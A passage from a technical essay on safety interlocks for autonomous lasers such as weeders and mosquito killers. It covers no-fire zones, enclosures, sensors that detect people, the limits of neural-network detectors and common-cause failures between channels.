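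The forbidden angle shrinks with distance, so a sensor that overestimates a person's distance produces a zone that is too narrow. If the person is at 2 metres and the sensor reports 8, the interlock forbids 7 degrees instead of 22. The beam could then pass 25 centimetres from the middle of the person's body, which is inside the 30 centimetres allowed for the body. When the distance is uncertain, the interlock should use the shortest distance consistent with the measurement.

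Each permit covers only one aim point, so the laser is off while the mirror turns, and the zone leaves out the mirror's movement between targets. If the laser stayed on, the interlock would have to clear every direction along the way. A mirror that swings the beam 10 degrees in 5 milliseconds moves it 1.4 metres sideways at a distance of 8 metres, faster than anyone could get out of the way.

### The separation distance used for machinery

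Factories have long had a similar problem with presses and robots. A light curtain or scanner has to be far enough from the machine that a person can't reach the danger before it stops. For years engineers used the formula

$$S = K \cdot T + C,$$

where $S$ is the *separation distance*, $K$ the speed of approach, $T$ the time to stop, and $C$ the distance that part of a body can move past the sensor before the sensor reacts. The current standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), separates out further allowances. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, the formula is now

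$$S = K \cdot T + D_{DS} + Z.$$

$D_{DS}$ replaces $C$, and $Z$ covers supplementary distances such as measurement error. $K$ is 1,600 millimetres a second for walking and 2,000 for a moving hand or arm.

Suppose a scanner monitors the ground around a weeder, and the beam shuts off 0.2 seconds after a walking person enters the scanner's view. $K \cdot T$ is then 320 millimetres. The old formula adds a customary 850 millimetres for an outstretched arm, for a total of 1,170 millimetres. The new formula adds another 100 millimetres for measurement error, which brings the total to 1,270. If the person runs at 5 metres a second, $K \cdot T$ is 1 metre and the total is nearly 2 metres.

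The running case matters because the ISO standard leaves out running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and over. Children visit farms, and nobody controls who crosses a field. The standard also excludes radiation hazards, so a laser designer can use the formula's reasoning but can't claim that following the standard makes the laser safe.

The two uses differ most in where the measurement starts. $S$ is the distance between the detection zone and the hazard zone. A press's hazard zone ends at the press, but a laser's extends as far as its light stays above the MPE. If a reflection can leave the housing and stay dangerous for 11 metres, the boundary has to be more than 12 metres from the machine, not 1.3. If the housing stops every reflection, 1.3 metres from the housing may be enough.

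ISO measures $T$ from the moment the sensor reacts. Software that recognises people may need several images before it reacts, and a person keeps walking in the meantime, so a laser designer should include that delay in $T$.

A boundary sensor also misses anyone already inside when the machine starts. ISO therefore requires further protection against a restart wherever a whole person fits inside the guarded area. For a weeder, this could be a second sensor covering the ground between the boundary and the housing, or a walk around the machine before each start.

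### Fixed zones, moving zones and time windows

A fixed zone protects a known place, such as a road, a farmhouse or a footpath, even if no sensor detects the person there. On a moving machine, the interlock has to repeatedly convert the zone's position on the map into forbidden beam angles, using the machine's own position and heading. An error of 1 degree in the heading moves the edge of the zone by 84 centimetres at a distance of 48 metres. If the satellite-navigation signal is lost, the interlock cannot calculate the angles, and the machine should stop firing in any direction that might lead to a protected place.

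A moving zone follows a detected person, so the machine can keep working elsewhere in the field, whereas a fixed zone covering every position a person could occupy would forbid the whole field. But a moving zone exists only while the system detects the person, so it does not protect anyone the system misses.

Time windows suit objects that move predictably, so telescopes use them to keep their lasers off satellites. The Laser Clearinghouse, a US Space Command office, checks lasers whose light could reach satellites and harm their optics. The Gemini South telescope in Chile sends it the coordinates of every target a week before using the laser (Neichel, Rigaut and colleagues, 2014, *Gemini multi-conjugate adaptive optics system review II*). The Clearinghouse returns a file listing when the laser may point at each target. Software reads the file and operates the shutters, and each interruption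 takes between 30 seconds and a minute of the astronomers' time.

Each window is valid for one direction as well as one period. If the telescope has to move more than 5 arcminutes (a twelfth of a degree) from its approved position, the laser must stop. Issuing windows a week ahead is safe only because satellites keep to their orbits, so a satellite that changes course would make the list wrong.

The Clearinghouse bases its assessment on the worst case. US Space Command's *Laser Registration Form* (2023) asks for the narrowest angle at which the beam can spread and tells owners to ignore blurring from turbulence and vibration. The assessment normally assumes that the air absorbs none of the beam. A laser in the lowest hazard category needs no further action, while one in the highest needs some way to reduce the risk, such as time windows.

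The form also covers lasers that focus at a point and spread out beyond it, as a weeder's does. An owner can register that wider spread unless the system can also emit a parallel beam and has no stop to prevent it. A similar rule would be good for weeders. A designer should count on the 48-metre hazard distance only if the lens can't fall out or shift, because without the lens the distance could be many times longer.

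People's movements are less predictable than orbits, so a farm can use time windows only where somebody controls who is present. A grower could allow firing between shifts, with the gates locked. That reduces the number of people at risk, but the system would still need the human-detection channel to protect a trespasser or a worker who returns for a forgotten tool. Aircraft are also too unpredictable for a list of time windows drawn up a week ahead.

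### Walls, mirror sensors and software limits

The most dependable way to enforce a no-fire zone is with a solid object, such as a mechanical stop, because it works even when the computer sends a wrong command. Augustoni describes a trailer-mounted laser at a US test site whose telescope turns on a pivoting mount. Stops limit the mount's movement to keep the beam out of the airspace that aircraft use.

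But a mechanical stop is fixed to the machine, so it tilts when the machine does. If the stop keeps the beam at least 10 degrees below the horizontal on level ground, a 10-degree lean can raise the beam to the horizontal. A fixed stop also can't enforce a no-fire zone that moves with a walking person.

A *skirt*, a curtain that hangs from the housing to the ground, stops reflections as well as the direct beam. OSHA notes that in factories the gap between such an enclosure and the material below is often less than a quarter of an inch, or about 6 millimetres. Rough soil makes so small a gap impossible. If the skirt ends 5 centimetres above the ground, 40 centimetres from the target, light that leaves the target at up to 7 degrees above the horizontal can pass beneath it. Ten metres away, that light can reach 1.25 metres above level ground, about a child's eye level. Flexible strips that drag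 along the soil would close most of the gap, though stones and crop rows would still push them aside.

The skirt must withstand the beam as well. OSHA warns that enclosure materials can catch fire above 10 watts per square centimetre. The direct beam of the 100-watt laser exceeds that level until about a metre beyond its focus, so it could burn through a plastic curtain within that distance. Metal or flame-resistant fabric is better.

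An interlock with mirror sensors can enforce changing no-fire zones by comparing the measured mirror angle with an updated list of forbidden directions. Turning the mirror by one degree turns the beam by two, so keeping the beam's pointing error within half a degree requires keeping the mirror's error within a quarter of a degree. The sensor can't detect a bent mount or a shifted lens further along the beam. A second camera that checks where a weak, harmless guide beam lands would reveal both.

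Limits in the targeting software are cheapest and can follow any shape, but they fail when that software fails, so they are useful only for avoiding requests to fire that would be refused anyway. A weeder could combine the other methods, using a housing to block directions that are never safe and mirror sensors for directions that are safe only some of the time.

Another option is to move the laser itself instead of steering its beam. In *Design and Implementation of a Robotized Laser Module for Weed Control*, Blanco, Emmi and Fernández propose using belts to move a 40-watt laser over the weeds, as a 3D printer moves its nozzle. A laser on such a frame can always point straight down, so no software error can turn it towards the horizon. The calculated accuracy is better than 0.2 millimetres, although Blanco and colleagues leave the effect of rough ground to later work. The design is also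 slower. They calculate that it takes about 3 seconds to treat seven weeds, or roughly 430 milliseconds per weed, while each laser on the commercial weeder spends 180 milliseconds on a weed.

### Enclosure and wavelength before detection

The human-detection channel doesn't have to catch anything that the housing stops. A housing works without having to recognise a person in a dusty coat or react within 200 milliseconds. According to OSHA, a fully enclosed class 1 machine needs no further controls for its operator in normal use. A weeder can't be fully enclosed because its underside has to be open, but it can come much closer than a machine that fires across a field.

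Blanco and colleagues designed a one-piece, open-bottomed housing for their laser and suggest adding flaps down to the ground "if necessary". The reflections calculated above are a strong reason to fit the flaps from the start, at least with a laser in the retinal band. The housing exists only as a design, so nobody has measured how much light escapes from it.

A less dangerous wavelength also protects people whom no sensor has detected. Moving the example laser from 1,070 to 2,000 nm cuts the hazard distance by more than three-quarters. The reduction can be far larger for very short pulses. Augustoni calculated that 10-millijoule pulses lasting 2 nanoseconds at 1,064 nm were dangerous to the naked eye out to 2,640 metres. At 1,550 nm, pulses of the same energy were below the limit as soon as they left the telescope.

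WeLASER, a European research project, built its weeder around a 2,000-nm fibre laser. The prototype drives itself through the crop, finds each weed's growing point with a trained vision system and aims the laser at it. It completed its first stage of development in 2023, according to AgriTechTomorrow's *WeLASER, CLOSER TO PESTICIDE-FREE AGRICULTURE* (2023). Water absorbs light far more strongly at 2,000 nm than at 1,070 nm, and young weeds are mostly water, so the safer wavelength also suits weeding. The main drawback is that such lasers cost more than common diode lasers.

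The project did not rely on the wavelength alone for safety. The Hannover laser centre (LZH) took on developing protection for farmers and machine operators, according to its *WeLASER*. Andreasen, who presented the project's results, also called for infrared cameras and sensors that stop the vehicle before it gets too close to people or animals.

*Realization of laser safety during outdoor laser material processing* (Hennigs, Hustedt and colleagues, 2020), also from the Hannover centre, describes a harder case, a handheld 2.5-kilowatt fibre laser that could cut metal at accident scenes with untrained bystanders nearby. It gives calculated exposures at distances of up to 5 metres from the cut. That range is plausible for scattered light, since the formula for a rough white surface gives a hazard distance of 4 metres at 1,070 nm. The direct beam would reach much further, so the safety plan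 puts switches and sensors on the device and adds curtains and *beam dumps*, blocks that absorb the light behind the cut. Safety officers control the scene, and the people there wear goggles.

This plan shows that physical barriers can be used outdoors when the target is within arm's reach. It is for a demonstration, so it doesn't prove that the measures work at a real accident. A weeder also works on targets within arm's reach, and it can carry its barriers with it.

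Not everyone accepts that enclosure should come first. Even OSHA says total enclosure is "in many instances, an expensive overreaction to the real hazards" and recommends calculating the hazard zone to find where protection is necessary. The objection is stronger for lasers with distant targets, because no housing can surround a drone hundreds of metres away. In *Quantitative laser safety analysis for application of high-energy lasers*, Böker, Schwarz-Hemmert and Netzler (2014) argue that assuming exposure below the MPE everywhere around an outdoor high-energy laser is impracticable. They instead estimate the likelihood and severity of each kind of accident, then reduce the risks that are too high before a field test begins.

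The argument is convincing for lasers of that kind, but it doesn't justify leaving out a weeder's housing, because a weeder's targets are all within about a metre. The probabilities are also hard to apply to a weeder. A test range has controlled access, and its laser might fire only a few times a day. At the commercial weeder's 480,000 pulses an hour, even a one-in-a-billion chance of injury per pulse would mean an injury about every 2,000 hours of work on each machine.

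## Sensors that detect people, and what each one misses

A housing can't fully close the gap beneath a laser weeder, and a laser that shoots insects in open air has no housing. Where no housing blocks the light, the interlock needs sensor evidence that the beam's path is clear. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on what the sensor tests for.

### Three questions

A sensor can detect people, or anything that doesn't belong, such as an object that wasn't there a moment ago. It can also test whether the path is clear by checking for a signal that gets through only when the path is empty.

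If a worker kneels behind a row of maize, hidden by the leaves, a person detector detects no one, and a change detector registers no change because the leaves were already there. Both allow the laser to fire. A clear-path sensor doesn't detect the worker either, but it prevents firing because the leaves block its signal.

| Question | Basis for reporting "clear" | If something hides the person |
|---|---|---|
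| Is there a person? | Nothing looks, moves or radiates like a human | Fires |
| Is there anything that doesn't belong? | The scene matches the expected one | Fires if the hiding object is part of that scene |
| Is the path shown to be clear? | A signal has crossed the whole path | Refuses |

The clear-path sensor also prevents firing when its lens is dirty, its power fails or an unforeseen object appears. Health checks can detect a dead or frozen camera, but not a leaf blocking a working camera's view of a person.

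Stopping the laser whenever something blocks the sensor's view causes false stops. If a blowing leaf, a bird or a hare blocks the view once a minute for half a second, and the laser resumes by itself, a machine that treats 8,000 weeds a minute skips about 67 each time, or less than 1% of its work. But in maize two metres high, the crop would always block a sensor that looks across the field, so the laser would never fire.

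Designers can reduce false stops by checking a smaller space, such as the beam's path. A weeder's beam travels less than a metre from lens to soil, but the weed is always in that path, so the interlock can't require it to be empty. The interlock could instead block firing whenever anything rises above the height of the crop. A hand flat on the soil is only about 3 centimetres thick and would be mistaken for a seedling, so another sensor has to detect it at the edge of the housing.

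### Signals that a person interrupts

The table gives typical figures for the main sensor types. Its last column shows how far someone walking at 1.6 metres a second moves during one reading. Software that needs several readings to detect a person takes longer.

| Sensor | Range | Time for one reading | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | up to about 20 m | 10–20 ms | 2–3 cm |
| Guard beams | the length of the working beam | a few ms | about 1 cm |
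| Safety laser scanner | 4–9 m | 60–120 ms | 10–19 cm |
| Depth camera | up to about 10 m | 33 ms | 5 cm |
| Thermal camera | tens to hundreds of metres | 17–110 ms | 3–18 cm |
| Safety radar | 5–9 m | 100 ms | 16 cm |
| Ordinary camera with a neural network | tens of metres | 40–160 ms | 6–26 cm |

A *light curtain* is a row of infrared beams between two posts. The machine runs only while every receiver detects its beam, so a hand, a crooked post or a failed lamp will stop it. The beam spacing sets the smallest object the curtain reliably detects, about 14 millimetres for a finger and 30 for a hand. In *KoARob*, a robot safety study from the University of Augsburg, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif call light barriers very reliable but object that the robot has to stop even for a worker in no danger.

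A light curtain along the bottom of a weeder's housing would detect a hand reaching under the skirt, but it would also trip on every crop plant. It misses anyone who is already past it. A shiny metal panel nearby can also make it miss a hand by reflecting light around the hand to the receiver, so installers have to keep curtains away from such surfaces.

Capacitive sensors, which respond to a body's effect on an electric field, could also monitor the skirt. They reach only a few centimetres and are sensitive to their surroundings, as Bermuth and colleagues note. Wet leaves would probably set them off too.

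*Guard beams* work like a light curtain around the laser's path. Engineers use them in laser power beaming, which sends energy as light to a distant receiver that turns it into electricity. A ring of weak, harmless beams surrounds the strong one, and the laser shuts off if any guard beam fails to arrive. An arm can't reach the strong beam without crossing the ring, and somebody already in the path at the start would also block the ring.

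The ring has to be wide enough for the cut-off to act in time. If the laser takes 5 milliseconds to stop, a hand moving at 2 metres a second travels 1 centimetre in that time, and a bird flying at 15 metres a second travels 7.5 centimetres. A ring with a radius of 6 centimetres needs 27 guard beams to keep the gaps between them below 14 millimetres.

Guard beams give the best evidence that the laser's path is clear, but they need a receiver at the far end or a reflector to return their light. A weeder's beam ends in the soil, where there is neither. The Photonic Fence has a second tower that could carry a reflective strip, though the guard beams would have to turn with the laser. Guard beams also don't protect a bystander to the side of the path from laser light reflected off the target.

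A *safety laser scanner* sweeps infrared pulses through a flat plane and times the echoes. In an open field, most pulses hit nothing and return no echo, so the scanner has to treat a missing echo as "clear". It therefore misses a polished surface that deflects the pulse. Tilting the scanner so that its plane meets the ground a few metres away largely solves this problem. The soil then returns an echo from a known distance, and the scanner works as a clear-path sensor because the interlock can block the laser whenever that echo is missing or comes from a different distance.

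The height of the scan plane is harder to choose. A level plane 30 centimetres above the soil passes over a person lying flat, while one at 15 centimetres would detect that person but also hit most crops. A scanner set to detect objects 70 millimetres wide can detect an adult's leg but can miss a small child's.

A *depth camera* measures the distance to every point in its picture, either by timing infrared light or by comparing the views of two lenses. Pointed down at the ground around the housing, it works like a tilted scanner but covers an area instead of a line. Bermuth and colleagues describe Veo FreeMove, a certified commercial system for factories in which each camera has two sensors whose readings can be compared. The system sorts what it measures into background, robot and "person or unknown", so it treats an unfamiliar object as a person.

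Depth cameras that use infrared light can miss people because outdoor sunlight can overwhelm the infrared, black clothing reflects little of it, and a finger can be too thin to detect. Two-lens cameras need visible texture to match their two views. If the camera can't measure a point, the interlock should treat that point as blocked. A false measurement is more dangerous than a missing one. A mirror-like panel makes the camera report the longer distance to whatever the panel reflects, so the space in front of the panel looks emptier than it is.

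### Signals that come from the person

Thermal cameras record the infrared light that warm objects give off, at wavelengths of around 10,000 nm. They work in the dark and can find people far away. With 640 pixels across a 45-degree view, one pixel covers 6.5 centimetres at 50 metres. An adult is about eight pixels wide, but a child's head showing above the crop is only two or three.

A person stands out in a thermal image only if their temperature differs from the background's. The outer surface of clothing is often around 30°C. On a sunny day, bare soil can warm from 20°C at dawn to 45°C at noon, so at some time in the morning it matches the clothing's temperature and the person nearly disappears. Later the person shows up as a cool shape on hot ground, and software that looks only for warm shapes misses them.

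Window glass blocks the long-wave infrared that thermal cameras detect but lets visible and near-infrared lasers through, so the beam can reach a person behind a greenhouse wall or patio door whom the camera can't detect. Bermuth and colleagues cite an earlier robot system that combined thermal images with other sensors and still missed people at least 4% of the time.

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. It works through dust and, to some extent, through leaves, so it may detect a person whom every camera misses. However, it measures direction poorly. A 60-gigahertz radar with an antenna 5 centimetres wide has an angular resolution of about 6 degrees, or half a metre at 5 metres. That is precise enough to stop a machine when anyone is near, but too coarse to steer a beam past them.

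Many radars filter out whatever isn't moving, because soil, posts and the machine's own frame return strong echoes. The same filter can remove a worker who is kneeling still. A radar can detect breathing, which moves the chest by a few millimetres, but one breath takes about four seconds. When the radar moves with the machine, the soil and plants also appear to move, which makes it harder to separate a person from them.

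Workers can also wear radio tags. In *AI-Driven Safety Systems*, Di Paco, Burattini and colleagues (2025) combined tags in workers' clothing with cameras around a lathe and a robot. A tag can identify a worker who looks unlike anything in the camera system's training images, but tags can't detect people who aren't wearing them, such as a visiting child.

### A size limit in a mosquito killer

In Photon Matrix, a laser mosquito killer from Changzhou in China, the rule for choosing targets was also meant to protect people. In July 2025 the prototype relied on fixed criteria instead of AI, according to Notebookcheck's *PhotonMatrix prototype eliminates mosquitoes using laser following real-time detection*. It fired at objects between 2 and 20 millimetres long that moved slower than 1 metre a second. People, pets and birds were supposed to be safe because they are larger.

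Anyone can read a fixed rule and test it at its limits, which is an advantage over a trained network. But a sensor measures only the visible part of an object. An adult's fingertip is about 16 millimetres wide, so one sticking out from behind the arm of a chair looks as large as a permitted insect, and it usually moves slowly enough to pass the rule. A 15-millimetre gap in a hedge exposes a patch of the same size on the face behind it, which may include an eye.

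An error in distance has the same effect, because the device calculates an object's size from its apparent width and distance. A child's wrist 4 centimetres wide looks as wide at 4 metres as a 15-millimetre object does at 1.5 metres.

A mosquito 10 centimetres in front of someone's nose is still the right size to be a target, so measuring the insect correctly doesn't reveal the person behind it. According to *Photon Matrix Anti-Mosquito Laser Dome. Is it real?* (Henry, 2026), the company has a separate rule that the laser doesn't fire when the system detects something outside the permitted target profile. That should protect a person in full view, but it may not protect someone behind a hedge if the device has accepted the hedge as part of the scene.

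The device has changed since the prototype, and the company now says it combines lidar (which measures distance with laser light), radar and AI vision, according to Fox Business' *Laser-wielding mosquito killer hits market promising to track and zap backyard pests*. The device also measures the distance to the background and shuts the laser off if it finds nothing solid within range. This is useful because the laser could otherwise fire at a flying target with nothing behind it to stop the beam, but a person's face would also count as a solid background. The check would be stronger if the background had to be at the same distance as when the room was empty.

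The added sensors might reject the fingertip and the eye as targets, but the company's published claims don't establish whether they do. Leong (2026), in *AI Laser Turret Uses Self-Driving Car Sensors To Obliterate Mosquitoes*, still reports a size filter of 2 to 20 millimetres.

A mistake could be serious because both of the system's wavelengths reach the retina. Henry gives them as 450 nm, a visible blue, for the outdoor version and 976 nm, which is invisible, for the bedroom version. Being invisible does not make the indoor beam safer for the eye, although New Atlas' *Laser-beam mosquito shooter is now available for preorder* describes that laser as safe for enclosed spaces. Commenters on that article wrote that the housing carries a class 4 label and an instruction to wear protective glasses. If they are right, the label is hard to reconcile with the company's claim, reported by Fox Business,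 that the system is safe for pets and children.

By June 2026 the Photon Matrix project had more than 4,000 backers and $2.7 million, but was having difficulty with sensor calibration and Western safety rules (Xia, 2026, *China’s AI-powered laser mosquito zapper goes viral after crowdfunding success*). Mass production had begun by late August, and the company expected the first units to reach buyers that month (Free Press Journal, 2026, *China's Laser Mosquito Killer Is Now In Mass Production*). Its online shop takes pre-orders and lists shipping within 120 days (Photon Matrix, *Laser Mosquito Air Defense Store*). In August Henry found little independent testing and advised buyers to check which certifications apply to the exact model.

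### Trained networks as a safety sensor

Ordinary cameras with a neural network are the cheapest way to recognise people at a distance, and a weeder already has cameras. People disagree about whether such a network may be part of a safety function. Two German studies of factory robots have the most useful numbers.

In the Augsburg experiment, a robot arm lifted returned parcels onto a table while a worker unpacked and sorted them. Five stereo cameras filmed the worker. Three networks located 13 points on the body, such as the wrists, knees and head, and the robot stopped if any part of the worker came too close. Bermuth and colleagues chose networks that work differently, hoping that one would find what another missed. Two used only colour images, and the third also used measured distances.

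The test used 1,100 labelled images of 10 people. The two colour networks found 99.6% and 99.3% of the people in the images. The network that used distance data found everyone, but 11% of its detections matched no real person. None of the three networks located every joint to within half a metre.

Bermuth and colleagues then compared two ways of combining the results. The first stopped the robot whenever the networks disagreed, which happened in 21% of the images. The second treated every position that any network proposed as occupied. Every real joint was then within 30 centimetres of a proposed position, but about 12% of the proposed joints were more than half a metre from any real one, so this method also blocked space where nobody was.

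The reported result is 100% reliability, though only over a short time. But the test used only 1,100 images. Even if they were all independent, a system that failed on one image in 370 would have a 5% chance of a perfect score. Many of the images were taken a tenth of a second apart and showed the same few people, so the evidence is weaker than that. The three networks also shared cameras, so a camera fault could affect all of them.

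The study's own, much more cautious safety assessment puts the system in category B, the most basic structure in the machinery standard ISO 13849, because the three networks feed a single channel and one program checks the distances. Its self-tests would reveal fewer than 60% of dangerous failures. To reach a certifiable level, the system would have to be shown to average at least three years between dangerous failures.

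The other study, *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, 2026), reports many more misses. Using three ceiling cameras above a robot arm, the network missed 1,897 of 7,532 people, or about 25%. The test deliberately included difficult cases, such as people hidden behind boxes or completely covered, so it shows where the network fails but not how often it would fail on an ordinary day.

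Their target was fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They calculate that combining nine consecutive pictures would be enough, because the chance of missing somebody nine times in a row is

$$0.2518^9 \approx 0.000004.$$

Kurzidem and colleagues point out that this holds only if the misses are independent. Usually the misses are correlated. A person tying a shoe, for example, looks almost the same in the ninth picture as in the first, so a network that misses them once will probably miss them again.

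The calculation also compares a chance per group of pictures with a limit per hour. At 30 pictures a second, there are 12,000 groups of nine in an hour. If somebody stayed in the danger area, the system would miss them in all nine pictures of a group about once every 20 hours, even if the misses were independent. Each group also takes 0.3 seconds, during which a person walks 48 centimetres.

The network missed the kinds of people who would be common on a farm. Kurzidem and colleagues list people who are partly hidden, crouching or lying down, or wearing unusual clothes such as a fire suit. Farm workers crouch to pull weeds, the crop hides their legs, and some wear full spray suits. Bermuth and colleagues rely on a factory's control over its lighting and its workers' clothing, but a grower can't control the light in a field or the clothes of whoever walks across it.

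As a fallback, the Fraunhofer system has a conventional motion-detection program, which can find a moving person whom the network doesn't recognise. On a weeder, the whole scene moves past the camera and the leaves blow about, so simple motion detection would trigger constantly. Even in a factory, both methods could miss a worker who crouches and keeps still.

The wider objection is that nobody has an accepted way to show that a trained network is safe enough. Conventional software can be tested against a specification, but a network has training pictures instead, and no set of pictures covers every way a person can look. Kurzidem and colleagues find that current machinery standards give little guidance on how to show this or what to measure, and that the most promising new standard is unfinished. Di Paco and colleagues also acknowledge that it is difficult to determine the safety rating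 of their AI supervisor.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't rule out every use of a network. Bermuth and colleagues want networks mainly because depth sensors can't distinguish a hand from a head, and a robot may touch a hand but must keep away from a head. A laser interlock doesn't need that distinction, because the beam must not hit any part of a person. It can treat every unexplained object as a person, as Veo FreeMove does, though this causes more false stops.

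A network can still help by adding vetoes. If it recognises a person 20 metres away, well beyond a safety scanner's range, it can stop the laser early, and the other sensors still work as before if it misses someone. Letting the network overrule the scanner would make the interlock depend on a judgement that nobody yet knows how to certify. Designers will be tempted to do this to reduce false stops, such as when a leaf blocks the scanner, but a network that mistook a person for a leaf would cancel a correct stop.

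## Whether the human-detection channel is independent of the targeting classifier

A laser that picks its own targets injures a bystander when two things happen on the same occasion: the machine aims where a person is, and the human-detection channel misses that person. Engineers call an occasion on which a safety function has to act a *demand*, so every aim at a person is a demand on the interlock. For one encounter between a person and the machine, the chance of injury is

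$$P(\text{injury}) = P(\text{aim at person}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{aim at person}),$$

where the bar means "given". Testing the channel by itself measures something else, the share of all passers-by whom it misses. The two rates match only if the people at whom the machine aims are no harder to detect than anyone else.

Suppose the machine aims at a person in 1 of 10,000 encounters and the human-detection channel misses 1 person in 1,000. If these errors are independent, 1 encounter in 10 million ends in an injury. But suppose the machine aims at people mostly because it mistakes muddy green boots for weeds, and the mud also makes the channel miss one in five of those people. Then 1 encounter in 50,000 ends in an injury, 200 times as many, even though each part performs as well as before when tested separately.

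This can happen even when the classifier is correct. Someone crouching to pull weeds is closer to the laser's real targets than someone walking past, and is also harder to detect.

### A "person" class in the targeting network

The cheapest way to add human detection is to train the targeting network to recognise people as well as weeds and crops. Such a network often turns its raw scores $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

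$$p_{\text{person}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{person}}}}{e^{z_{\text{weed}}} + e^{z_{\text{crop}}} + e^{z_{\text{person}}}}.$$

If the classifier gives a boot a 0.95 probability of being "weed", at most 0.05 is left for "person". The same error aims the laser at the boot and prevents the veto, so $P(\text{miss} \mid \text{aim at person})$ is close to 1 for this kind of mistake.

Some networks score each class separately, so "weed" and "person" can both score high. Both scores still come from the same inner layers, and if those layers have lost the outline of a boot, neither score can reflect it. Retraining also affects both scores, even when a grower retrains the network only to add an unusual weed.

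Running the same network again doesn't help much either. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. In a clicking task, a second run of the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the first run's errors, and a different model was better at detecting errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), similar models had to follow paths through a picture. When two runs of one model both failed, they gave the same wrong answer 42% to 74% of the time. A weeder's network would probably do worse as its own check, because such networks normally give the same output for the same picture.

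A "person" class can still be useful as an extra veto, but designers shouldn't count it as a second channel when they calculate the risk.

### What two channels can share

In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables several channels together. The table is ordered along the path from the light in the field to the interlock. The *pretrained backbone* is the lower part of a network, which developers often take from a model already trained on millions of general pictures.

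| Shared part | A failure that disables both channels | A design that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Leaves hide a kneeling worker | A second viewpoint, or a clear-path sensor that refuses when something blocks it |
| Window | Mud covers the glass | Separate windows, each with a dirt check |
| Camera | The picture freezes | A second sensor of another kind |
| Exposure | Low sun washes out the picture | Separate exposure control, or a sensor with its own light source |
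| Calibration | A knock turns the camera, so both channels put the person in the wrong place | Separate mounts and calibration files |
| Clock | A wrong time stamp makes an old picture look fresh | Separate clocks that the interlock compares |
| Image cropping | The software trims away the edge where the person is | The full picture, straight from the sensor |
| Processor | It overheats, and both results come late | Separate processors, each with a watchdog |
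| Power | A dip in voltage corrupts both computers | Separate supplies with voltage monitors |
| Pretrained backbone | It represents a person in a hooded spray suit much like a sack | A different backbone, or a method without a network |
| Training images | They include no children | Separately collected images |
| Labels | Annotators skipped people half hidden by crops | Separate annotators and written rules |
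| Development team | Everyone assumes that people stand upright | Separate teams and an outside review of assumptions |
| Output wire | It sticks at "clear" | Separate wires, each with a constantly changing signal |

Some shared failures matter less because they are obvious. If the power fails completely, for example, the interlock issues no permit. But a gap in the training images for both channels triggers no alarm. Both can miss the same person while passing their health checks and reporting "clear", which leaves the interlock no disagreement to detect.

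Using different sensors removes several shared weaknesses, but not all of them. Radar and lidar can both miss a stationary object because their software has difficulty telling it from the background, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). A worker who kneels still could therefore go undetected by both, even though they work on different physical principles. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns about frozen pictures and delays that arise before a system combines its sensors' data. If a camera and a lidar send their data through one overloaded link, both may show the field as it was half a second ago, and a person walks 80 centimetres in that time.

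Image cropping is easy to overlook because it looks like a convenience for the targeting software. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in cars. The standard safety analysis rated hands-off driving as needing no special safety measures because the driver remains responsible. But if the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver lets go of the wheel at the wrong moment. In a weeder, any program that handles the human-detection channel's images is part of the interlock and needs the same scrutiny.

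Annotators have to draw a box around every object, and a missing box can damage a network's performance, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). If the annotators skipped half-hidden people, the human detector and the targeting classifier may both learn to treat such people as background. A test that uses the same labels would then count those misses as correct. The National Academies report recommends that a separate team collect the test data.

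A design mistake at the output can disable a channel that works, as happened in an aircraft incident. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain why in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one selected as healthier couldn't send its commands. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the warning computer discarded its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. That rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. The investigators recommended that the separate unit always be able to trigger the warning. For the same reason, a human-detection veto should never depend on what the targeting computer reports about its own health.

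### The arithmetic of shared misses

If two channels each miss 1 person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in a million encounters. The two channels could be two human-detection sensors, or one such sensor and the targeting system, which counts as missing a person whenever it aims at one.

Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both. Out of a million people, each channel misses 1,000, and 50 of these are the same people. The joint figure is about 1 in 20,000, which is 50 times worse. Engineers call the shared fraction the *beta factor*. With $p$ for each channel's miss rate,

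$$P(\text{both miss}) = \beta p + \left[(1-\beta)\,p\right]^2.$$

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 person in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,700 |

If the two channels fail independently, cutting each one's miss rate by a factor of ten cuts the rate at which both miss by a factor of a hundred. If 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss (a beta factor of 5%), the same improvement cuts the joint miss rate by a factor of only about ten. Lowering the beta factor from 5% to 1% then reduces joint misses more than halving both channels' miss rates does.

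The beta factor suits causes that are either present or absent, such as a power cut. Misses also coincide because some people are harder to detect than others, and the *Eckhardt–Lee model* describes this case. It gives every demand a difficulty $\theta$, the chance that a channel developed in a certain way fails on it. If two teams separately develop channels in that way, both fail on a given demand with probability $\theta^2$. Averaged over all demands, this is

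$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term is the result expected if the two failed independently. The second term is the variance of the difficulty, which can't be negative, so the pair does worse than an independent pair would unless all demands are equally hard.

For example, suppose that 1 person in 100 is hard to detect because they crouch among leaves. Each channel misses a tenth of those people and nobody else, so its overall miss rate is 1 in 1,000. Both channels miss the same person in a hundredth of the hard cases, or 1 person in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times the rate of 1 in 1,000,000 expected if their misses were independent, even though the channels share no parts.

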